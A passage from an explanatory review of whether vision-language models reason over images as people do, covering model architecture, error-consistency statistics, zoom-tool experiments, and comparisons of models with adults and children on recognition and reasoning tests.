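# Do vision-language models reason over images as people do? What error patterns and model internals show

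## What it would mean for a model to reason over images as people do

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a street and ask how many of the cyclists wear helmets, or give it a page of shapes and ask which one completes the pattern. The GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen families all include VLMs. Researchers often compare VLMs' test results with people's, and they tend to describe what happens inside the model in terms from psychology, such as seeing an object, attending to a region, searching a scene or inferring a rule.

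Each of these words implies something about how the model reaches its answer. Experiments support some of these implications. In other cases, the word only describes an outcome that resembles a person's. To distinguish these cases, we need to know something about how a VLM processes an image and define "as people do".

### How a model turns a picture into an answer

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder first cuts the picture into equal squares, or patches. Google's open model Gemma 3 takes a picture of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates that vector over many layers with information from the other patches. *From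 Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that by the last layer, the vectors capture both local detail and the structure of the whole picture.

Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 by 16 grid remains. The language part of the model receives the image as these 256 vectors, called visual tokens. Each represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels in the original. The number of tokens per image varies between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives 576 for LLaVA-1.5 and 256 for InternVL3.5, both open models. InternVL3.5 packs every block of four tokens into one.

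The connecting network converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, so the picture and text form a single sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL enter the language model's context in the same way as word vectors. The language model processes the whole sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

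The grid of visual tokens divides a picture by position, regardless of where objects begin and end. A red cup may spread over six tokens and share one of them with the table. Some earlier systems instead had encoders that produced one token for each likely object. If a model using a patch grid links red to the cup and brown to the table, which psychologists call binding, it must do so in later processing, because the grid does not group features by object.

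The image encoder and the language model also divide the work less cleanly than a diagram suggests. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a design in which features from three different depths of the image encoder feed into the first three layers of the language model. Visual information from several stages of processing therefore arrives after the language model has started its work, which complicates the claim that the encoder handles perception and the language model handles reasoning.

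Many newer systems generate reasoning tokens, which are text the model produces while working on a problem, before its final answer. Qwen3-VL comes in a "thinking" variant that does this and another that does not. Some models can also call image tools partway through that text. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes how a zoom tool works. The model writes a request containing the coordinates of a box, and a separate program crops the picture to that box and returns the crop as a new image. The model can then request a crop of the crop. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced the idea to a wide public with the models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. It described them as able to "think with images in their chain-of-thought", not just see them.

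### Same score, same errors, same strategy

The weakest claim of similarity between a model and a group of people is that they get the same score. A stronger claim is that they share an error pattern, meaning they fail on the same items and choose the same wrong answers. The strongest is that they use the same strategy, meaning the same procedure for getting from input to answer.

In 2026, we can learn little from accuracy scores about whether models reason over images as people do, because the best models match people on many picture tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) found that recent models describe film scenes of complicated social situations about as well as the top-ranked human describers. The five best models correctly answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test of questions that people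 find easy. When models and people both get nearly everything right, their scores are nearly equal even if they reason differently, and there are few errors to compare. Models still do worse than people on harder material, such as the IQ-style picture puzzles in *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), where three frontier models of 2026 scored below people on the abstract items, averaging between 41% and 71%.

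When two solvers make mistakes, comparing their errors can show whether they find the same things hard, which their scores alone can't. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 pictures right. They may miss the same ten, or each may miss a different ten. Researchers measure this overlap with error consistency (κ), which is how often both solvers are right or both are wrong on the same item, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

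Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, errors included, its strategy could still differ from theirs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort picks one element, moves everything smaller to one side of it and everything larger to the other, and repeats this within each side. Mergesort splits the list in half repeatedly until only single elements remain, then merges the pieces back together in order. Despite these different strategies, both return the same result for any list of numbers. The paper concludes that similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

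The neuroscientist David Marr provided the standard vocabulary for this in his book *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why; in sorting, it computes an ordered list. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the system represents its data along the way. The implementational level concerns the hardware, whether silicon, neurons or a person with numbered cards. Geirhos and colleagues use "strategy" as a synonym for "algorithm", so the question of whether a model reasons as people do belongs to the algorithmic level. The difference in hardware between a brain and a computer chip doesn't determine whether they use the same procedure, since a person with cards can carry out the same Mergesort as a computer.

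An observer can tell the two sorting programs apart in three ways, even though their outputs never differ. The first is to time them. A simple version of Quicksort that always picks the first element needs 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, while Mergesort never needs more than 9,000 for a list of that length. The second is to stop the programs halfway and look at the memory, where Mergesort will have built short ordered runs and Quicksort will have divided the list into small and large numbers. The third is to force one comparison to come out wrong and check whether the final list shows the kind of disorder expected from Mergesort or from Quicksort. This is a causal intervention, which in a vision-language model means changing an internal state and observing whether the output changes as hypothesized. All three methods have counterparts in research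 on vision-language models.

### When a psychological term is only a label

Psychologists explain a task by breaking it into separate mental operations, an approach called cognitive decomposition. To continue a row of shapes, for example, a person has to perceive the shapes, attend to the features that change, hold them in memory, infer the rule and apply it. Such a decomposition is a hypothesis about people, and decades of experiments support many of its parts. A VLM that solves the same puzzle might not use the same operations, or any operations that can be separated in this way.

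A description of a model is human-labelled when it uses the terms of human psychology without evidence that the process works as the human one does. "Attention" is the most familiar example. In the networks that VLMs run on, attention is an arithmetic operation in which the network updates the vector for one token by adding a weighted mixture of the vectors for other tokens. In psychology, attention is how a mind that cannot process everything at once selects some information at the expense of the rest. The two are similar in that both favour some inputs over others. But a high attention weight on an image patch does not by itself establish that the patch influenced the answer, let alone that the model selected it because its capacity was limited.

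The same label can also mean different things for different systems. Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the mistakes of nine models from 2017 to 2025 into types taken from vision science, including detection errors (the model misses an object) and recognition errors (it takes the object for something else). The older models contained a separate object detector, so the researchers could check whether it had drawn a box around the object in question. For the newer models, whose internals are not public, they asked follow-up questions, such as whether a certain person was holding anything, and counted a wrong answer as a detection error. The term therefore refers to the failure of a known component in the older models but to a pattern of answers in the newer ones. That pattern is useful to know, but it does not establish that the newer models have a detection stage.

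The zoom tool allows a more recent test, because an experimenter can interfere with the process that the label describes. With this tool, a model can request a crop of a distant sign, for example, and appear to take a closer look before it answers. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the crop had any effect by swapping it for one of the same size from elsewhere in the picture and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. On V\*, a test that requires finding small details in large photographs, between 35% and 73% of the runs of four open models were what the researchers call "calling without looking". In these runs, either the model already strongly favoured the right answer before it requested its first crop, or no crop changed the preference by even one percentage point more than the irrelevant one did.

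When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop in a run with an irrelevant one, the effect differed greatly between models. DeepEyes's accuracy on V\* barely changed, going from 83.3% to 83.8%, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of that fall came from runs in which the model kept requesting new crops until it hit the limit and never answered, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when the experimenters forced an answer. So "it zoomed in to look" accurately describes some runs but not others, even for the same model.

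Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, went further and trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without crops. It wrote the usual requests but got back only a line of text stating that the image had been skipped. On six tests it averaged 1.4 percentage points more than a version that received the crops. They infer that the useful part of the procedure is the text of the request, which already states where to look and what to look for. However, the original model, answering directly without tool training, scored higher on V\* (80.6%) than either version (78.0% and 78.5%), so there was little gain that the crops could have contributed to. Both studies used open models. Whether the crops matter more in closed commercial systems is unknown, since outsiders cannot swap the images there.

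If a crop changes the model's answer in the right direction, we can say that the model used the enlarged region. Calling the process human-like would require more evidence, for instance that the model zooms in when a person would need a second glance and stops when a person would have seen enough.

### Performance and competence

A wrong answer can mislead us about what a system knows as much as a right one can. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) brought the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to this field. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip.

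Performance can fall short of competence or exceed it, because behaviour depends on more than the ability in question. It falls short when something else interferes with the ability. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they know something about gravity even though they drop their toys out of clumsiness. Performance exceeds competence when something else substitutes for the ability, as when a pupil does well in an exam by memorising the answer sheet.

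Firestone gives several cases from machine vision in which a difference between people and networks shrank once researchers dealt with such obstacles. Image classifiers of the 2010s confidently assigned names like "crossword puzzle" to patterns that people found meaningless, but the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say whatever they liked. People picked the machine's answer more often than chance when Zhou and Firestone made them choose from such labels too. In another case, people's accuracy at naming an object from a small fragment of a photograph collapsed once the fragment shrank past a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy declined gradually. The experimenters had chosen those fragments to suit people, and when fragments were chosen to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

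Fair testing can also confirm a difference between people and machines. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks, an older type of image-recognition model, stayed at or near chance, although the task was simple and people and machines had the same response options. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

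Accuracy can overstate or understate current models' capacity for abstract reasoning, even on a single set of problems. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models coloured-grid puzzles, once as text and once as images, and asked for both the solution and the rule behind it. Judged by the rules they gave, the models were worse at the intended kind of abstraction than their accuracy suggested on text, but better than it suggested on images.

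Firestone's argument challenges the claim that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy. Two copies of the same program will fail on different inputs if one receives blurred data. A person and a VLM could, in principle, follow the same procedure and still make errors on different pictures, because the eye is sharp only at the centre of gaze while the model averages its input into a few hundred tokens. Different errors are therefore evidence of different strategies only to the extent that the conditions match. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also warns that experimenters' human point of view can influence how they interpret a machine's behaviour.

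Whether something counts as an obstacle in a test depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a VLM fails a puzzle because its encoder lost the decisive dot when averaging image patches. This failure is evidence that the model doesn't perceive small details as people do, but it doesn't show whether the model can infer rules.

### What response times can reveal, and which humans to compare with

Psychologists cannot pause a person's thinking and read out their memory, so they have relied heavily on timing. If a person handles the parts of a problem one after another, which is called serial processing, each additional part should add a roughly constant amount of time. If the person handles all the parts at once, additional parts should add little or no time. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits and then judge whether a further digit belonged to the set.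 Each digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response. The increase was the same for "yes" and "no" answers, so Sternberg concluded that people check the entire list even after they have found a match.

When response times rise with the number of items, that is good evidence that extra items add to the mental work, but it takes further experiments to establish that people process them one at a time. James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that parallel processing can produce the same rise if all the items share a limited capacity, so that each takes longer when there are more of them.

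A VLM that answers directly has no close equivalent, because it passes the visual tokens through the same fixed number of layers whether the picture is hard or easy. Reasoning tokens are a better candidate, since the model generates them one after another and can generate more for a harder problem. But a long reasoning text doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed all those steps. In the runs that Wang and colleagues classed as calling without looking, the model had already reached its final answer in the reasoning text before the crop in about 58% of cases.

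People differ in what they see and how they reason, which raises the question of which people a model should resemble. The same photograph of a dress looks black and blue to some and white and gold to others, but Firestone points out that nobody infers from this that their brains work on different principles. In the 1980s, psychologists who tracked eye movements during geometric puzzles described two common strategies. Some people work out what the missing figure must look like and then find it among the options, while others go through the options and rule them out. The same person may switch from the first strategy to the second when the puzzles get harder. A model could therefore fall within the range of human strategies without matching the average person.

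Careful studies use the human–human ceiling as their standard, which is how much people agree with one another on the same items. Murlidaran and Eckstein used it to test which parts of a picture a description depends on. They covered about a third of each image at a time, collected new descriptions from people and models, and noted which covered region changed the description most. They counted a model's result as an error only if its agreement with people was more than two standard deviations below the average agreement among people. The recent models made almost no mistakes of any other type, but still fell below that threshold on some pictures.

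## Do models and people fail on the same pictures? Object recognition

In a typical object recognition test, a person or a model picks the name of a pictured object from a list. Each answer is either right or wrong, so these tests are well suited to measuring error consistency (κ). Researchers first used κ to compare people with image classifiers in 2020 and have since applied it to VLMs.

### How to calculate error consistency

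Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 pictures, and the person gets 90 right and the model 95. Their observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. It will be high even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right.

We therefore need to know how much agreement to expect by chance. If the person's accuracy is p₁ and the model's is p₂, and their errors fall on pictures independently, both will be right with probability p₁p₂ and both will be wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding the two gives

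expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

In the example, this is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that the two solvers agree as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. Negative values mean that they agree less often than chance predicts. In the example, κ depends on how many of the model's five errors are among the person's ten:

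| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to check whether two people sort items into the same categories. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer was right, ignoring which object the person or model named. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement because both are wrong.

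Even in the best case in the table, κ is only 0.64, because the person makes five more errors than the model and so must be wrong on at least five pictures that the model gets right. In general, observed agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies, so κ can reach 1 only if the accuracies are equal. If one solver gets every picture right and the other doesn't, κ is always 0.

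*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret intermediate values of κ. Suppose a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some of the pictures, and is right or wrong at random on the rest, with the same accuracy as the person. Then κ equals the share of results it copied, so a κ of 0.3 corresponds to copying 30% of them. When the accuracies differ, κ generally reflects both the copying and the difference in accuracy. But when people get exactly half the pictures right, κ equals the copied share however accurate the model is, so Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for that balance when comparing several models with people.

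### Accuracy caught up faster than error patterns

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people's answers with those of 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used pictures that lacked much of the information in a normal photograph: 160 line drawings made by edge-detection software, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair.

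On the line drawings and the cue-conflict pictures, agreement between people and networks was close to chance. On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies.

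However, the reported accuracies keep κ low. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 only 14%, so κ can't exceed about 0.05, even if people also recognised every drawing that the network did. A value near zero was therefore almost inevitable and adds little to what the accuracies already showed. On the cue-conflict pictures, with the shape counted as the right answer, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 18%. That limits κ to about 0.12, so the measured 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The networks were plainly unlike people on these pictures, but the main evidence is the gap in accuracy rather than κ.

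The comparison was fairer on silhouettes because people averaged 75% and the networks scored between 24% and 56%. The networks agreed more with people on these images, and agreement rose with a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested more accurate models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, blurred or rotated photographs, and pictures with added noise. They compared these with the answers of 52 models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets.

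The models' errors remained less human-like than their accuracy. CLIP had the highest average κ with people, at 0.281. OpenAI had trained it to match 400 million images with their captions, and VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 later used its image encoder. Noisy Student was the most accurate model on the altered pictures, with 83% right, but its κ was only 0.169. AlexNet had almost the same κ (0.165) and got 43% right.

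These averages combine two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures), people did better than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ. On the other twelve sets, where models exceeded human accuracy, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

The cap on κ probably explains part of this difference. Improving a model brings its accuracy closer to people's where they are more accurate, so its κ can rise, but it widens the gap where the model is already more accurate, which lowers the cap. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can appear less similar to people because it is more accurate, even if it doesn't work differently. Researchers still use the 2021 pictures and human answers, for instance in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which reports both accuracy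 and error consistency.

By 2025, many of the old distortions no longer tested how models handle unfamiliar pictures, because training sets collected from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to occur in those training sets. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another, called "stickers", pastes up to 1,200 small patches from other pictures over the photograph.

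In the laboratory, 19 people gave 11,400 answers about these pictures. The average person got 47% right and the best person 55%. The most accurate vision model, a large image classifier, reached 67.5%. The two VLMs in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54% and 50%.

Li and colleagues give the range of κ between models and people as 0 to 0.4 in one part of their paper and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. With either range, κ was no higher overall than in the 2021 study, although the models had become much more accurate. They infer that the best models outperform people by using different strategies, which probably include using any background still visible around a hidden object.

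This inference depends on how well people agree with one another, which the study can't measure. Each participant saw different pictures, so there is only one human answer per picture. A κ of 0.4 would be low if two people typically reached 0.8 on these pictures, but close to the human level if they typically reached 0.45.

### What happens at the human–human ceiling

Researchers calculate a human–human ceiling by having several people label the same pictures, then averaging κ across every pair of people. The ceiling depends on the pictures. In the 2021 data, agreement between people often rose as a distortion became moderately strong and fell again when it became severe. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which compares convolutional networks, newer image classifiers and VLMs, therefore plots human–human agreement alongside the models' agreement at each level of distortion.

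*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) applied this standard to 45 models, using 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 comparison and the same ten people's answers. Fifteen of the models were image encoders, which can't answer in text, so the researchers used a simple classifier to match their vectors to the categories. Seven were small open VLMs, and the other 23 were commercial models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

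The ten people averaged 71.9% on these pictures, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The human–human ceiling was a κ of 0.489, and only four models reached it: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. For the other 30 models that were more accurate than people, the median κ was 78% of the ceiling. The table gives some of the results.

| Solver | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
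|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 (average pair) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP (encoder) | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Unequal accuracy explains much less of the disagreement here than in 2020. A person with average accuracy and Claude Opus 4.7 could in principle reach a κ of about 0.74, so the measured 0.329 mostly reflects which silhouettes the model got wrong. Newer models did not consistently make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than 4.6, but their errors matched people's much less. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a fairly weak rank correlation of 0.38.

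The ceiling is also an average over people who differed widely. Between pairs of people, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine as a group, κ ranged from 0.313 for the least typical person to 0.616 for the most typical. Of the 23 commercial models, 22 scored above 0.313, but the highest, Claude Opus 4.6, was below 0.616. A model can therefore fall below the ceiling and still agree with the group as well as some of its members do.

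Human-like errors on silhouettes did not carry over to a task in which models saw three photographs and chose the object least similar to the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer 40% of the time, while always choosing the same position would have scored 39%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 56%. People who repeated the task matched the most common human answer about 86% of the time.

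Athreya and Malladi present the silhouettes as a test of closure, a term from Gestalt psychology that they define as the perceptual completion of incomplete structures. The silhouettes lack colour and inner detail, but they are solid shapes with unbroken outlines, so a solver could recognise them without filling in any gaps. A model that does well has recognised objects by shape, but we can't tell from its answers whether it completed anything. The researchers also caution that agreement with people's behaviour does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

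### How many pictures a comparison needs

In the example with 100 pictures, one more shared error raises κ by 0.14. Real comparisons have the same problem, because this sensitivity depends on the number of pictures the solvers get wrong, which can be small even in a large test.

Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing as many pictures as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 pictures, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. When accuracy is close to 100% and there are few pictures, the estimates also tend to be too low, because in some draws one solver makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0.

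They then reanalysed the 2021 data. The main conclusion held that people agreed with one another more than the models agreed with people. But in the ranking of 52 models, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The results were similar for Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. CLIP had the highest κ there too, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

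The 2026 study used only 80 silhouettes. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pictures, so for one person and one model it would be around 0.4. Comparing the model with ten people reduces the noise from individual people, but not the uncertainty about whether another 80 silhouettes would give the same result. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the ceiling at 0.493 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short at 0.482, but that difference is too small to mean much. The difference of 0.26 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is more likely to be real. Both models saw the same pictures, so comparing them directly is more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

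The accuracy result is also uncertain. Of the 34 models with a higher average accuracy than people, only about a dozen had a confidence interval entirely above the human average.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver. They also suggest pictures on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Current models recognise ordinary photographs too well to stay within that limit, so researchers have to use degraded or unusual pictures. Their findings about errors on those pictures may not apply to the photographs that people usually give a VLM.

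### Can the same strategy produce different errors?

If similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, then a κ of zero rules one out. This first half of the argument depends on what causes the errors. Athreya and Malladi rewrite κ in a form that makes this easier to see:

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement).

For each picture, m is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the share of people who were right. The covariance, Cov(m, p), is positive if the model tends to be right on the pictures that more people get right. So κ measures whether the model and people tend to get the same pictures wrong.

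Two people can use the same strategy and still make different errors. If all the pictures are equally hard and each person slips at random on a quarter of them, both score 75%, but their slips are independent and their expected κ is 0. A shared strategy therefore produces similar errors only to the extent that errors come from the pictures rather than from lapses of attention or other noise. One pair among the ten people in the silhouette experiment had a κ of just 0.150. They may have used different strategies, or both may have made random errors.

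Viewing conditions can also make errors differ. In the 2021 study, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing. Geirhos and colleagues kept the exposure short to make the comparison fair. Most of the networks they tested pass information through their layers once, from input to output, whereas a human brain with more time sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that people might have scored higher with longer to look.

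Limited viewing time puts people at a disadvantage in comparisons with current VLMs. In the 2026 silhouette study, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, while the models had no comparable limit and some could generate reasoning tokens before answering. The finding that 34 models beat people therefore applies only to people who saw the images briefly.

Extra time can greatly improve people's recognition of objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people on upright and rotated objects. With unlimited time, they took about two seconds on average and recognised 98.9% of the rotated objects. When they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell from 98.0% to 90.2% on upright objects and much more on rotated ones. Some of their errors at this speed were similar to those of deep networks, and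 others were different.

If someone gets every rotated object right with unlimited time but makes mistakes at 40 milliseconds, the κ between their two sets of answers is 0, because one set contains no errors. The study suggests that recognising an unusual pose takes additional processing, which the noise pattern interrupts at 40 milliseconds and which starts to take place by about 150 milliseconds. If so, the person's strategy changes with the time available, and a model could share the fast part without the slow part. If the extra time only gave the person a clearer view, the same strategy would have produced both error patterns.

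Differences in viewing time also make it harder to compare κ across studies. Participants in the LAION-C experiment saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as those in the 2021 study and long enough to move their eyes and inspect several parts of it. The similar range of κ in the two studies is therefore weak evidence that models had not become more human-like in between, because the viewing conditions for people had changed too.

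### Can different strategies produce the same errors?

The second half of the argument, that solvers can make similar errors without sharing a strategy, is easier to confirm, because some pictures are too hard for almost any solver. Suppose a test has 50 clear photographs and 50 so badly damaged that nobody can do better than guess among 16 categories. Two solvers with completely different strategies will both get the clear ones right and almost all of the damaged ones wrong. Each scores about 53%, and they are both right or both wrong on about 94% of the pictures, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Their κ is 0.88, although they share only the ability to recognise clear photographs.

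A human–human ceiling doesn't solve this problem. Two people who took the same test would also have a κ of about 0.88, and a model would reach that ceiling by failing where there was nothing to recognise. Comparing pictures of similar difficulty helps. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ separately for each strength of a distortion and then averaged the results, so κ did not rise just because models and people both found severe distortions harder than mild ones. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers. If they did this across all five strengths together, some of the agreement they found reflects only how badly each picture was damaged.

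Their study also checked whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. They took a model that had not trained on the six distortions and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted pictures. A sharp rise in its accuracy would mean that the pictures did contain enough information.

One of the distortions redraws a photograph as bent vertical lines. At its highest strength, the model's accuracy rose from 19% to 90% after retraining. Its earlier errors therefore came from how it processed these pictures, and if people made the same errors, that would be informative about whether they process them similarly. With the strongest version of the stickers, which covers about 92% of the object, accuracy rose only from 8% to 14%, while guessing would give about 6%. A person and a model may both fail on these pictures only because the object is hidden.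 The test isn't perfect, since the retrained model may have relied on cues that people can't use, which Li and colleagues think is likely.

Shared training data can also lead to shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on versions of the photographs in the styles of various paintings. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but only 0.10 between the two ResNet-50s. On silhouettes, the values were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

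Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to appear with a category in those pictures but don't define it, such as grass behind a cow. If this is right, two networks with different designs may make similar errors because they learned similar cues.

A VLM could come to share people's errors in a similar way. Its training data consist largely of pictures that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so they may include many examples of views and objects familiar to people and few of unfamiliar ones. The model could then make errors on the same pictures as people without processing them as people do. A κ at the human–human ceiling is compatible with both this explanation and a shared strategy.

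κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer a solver gives, so it also can't distinguish a shared mistake from two unrelated guesses. Suppose two solvers can't make out a picture and guess independently among 16 categories. When both are wrong, they will name the same object only one time in fifteen.

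## Do they choose the same wrong answers? Children's tests and chart reading

A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test often indicates how the person went wrong, because test designers write the options to catch particular mistakes. In a matrix puzzle, the solver sees a grid of figures with one missing and chooses the figure that completes the pattern. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* describes four kinds of error on Raven's matrices, a widely used test of this type. People may repeat a figure from next to the gap, choose one unlike anything in the grid, follow the wrong rule, or choose a figure that is correct except for one feature. Error consistency (κ) counts all of these as equally wrong, even though someone who misses one feature has probably worked out most of the rule and someone who repeats a neighbouring figure may not have looked for one.

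Wrong answers can also change with age. *A Developmental Perspective on Young Children's Understandings of Paired Graphics Conventions* reports on an analogy task with pairs of pictures. When a pair showed a whole object and its cross-section, 59% of five-year-olds correctly matched it to another such pair, but 20% chose a before-and-after pair. The paper suggests they did so because someone has to cut an orange before its inside is visible. Ten-year-olds made this mistake much less often.

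Models may not favor the wrong answers that most resemble the right one. In *4MT-VLM*, Frey (2026) showed one person and 16 VLMs a computer-generated landscape and asked them to find it among four others, usually from a new viewpoint. The three wrong landscapes differed in how closely their layout resembled the right one. The person chose the closest of the three in 10 of 14 errors, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The models chose the closest landscape in 30% of their 1,092 errors, the middle one in 37% and the farthest in 33%, so similarity of layout had little or no influence on their choices.

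The choice of wrong option is more informative here than κ, which averaged 0.05 between the person and the models. κ could hardly have exceeded 0.13, because the person got 86% right and a typical model about 30%. However, the comparison uses only one person, and other people might make different errors.

### Six tests for children and models

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared VLMs with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 (1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada). The children gave about 309,000 answers on six tasks. In the vocabulary and sentence understanding tasks, they chose the picture that matched a word or sentence. The other four tasks were maths, matrix puzzles, theory of mind (questions about what story characters believe or feel) and mental rotation (choosing which of two shapes was a rotated copy of a third, not its mirror image).

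The researchers tested 19 open models, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered each English question at least ten times, with the options in varying order, so the researchers could estimate how often it chose each option.

Not all the children saw the same questions, because the tests adapt to the child and give harder questions to those who do well. Tan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In its basic form,

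probability of a right answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The versions the researchers used also allow for lucky guesses.

They then compared children and models at three levels. At the level of tasks, models tended to do well where children did well, and this correlation was higher for larger and more accurate models. Even the commercial models correlated less with children than two random halves of the children did with each other, mainly because models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results can change the correlation a lot.

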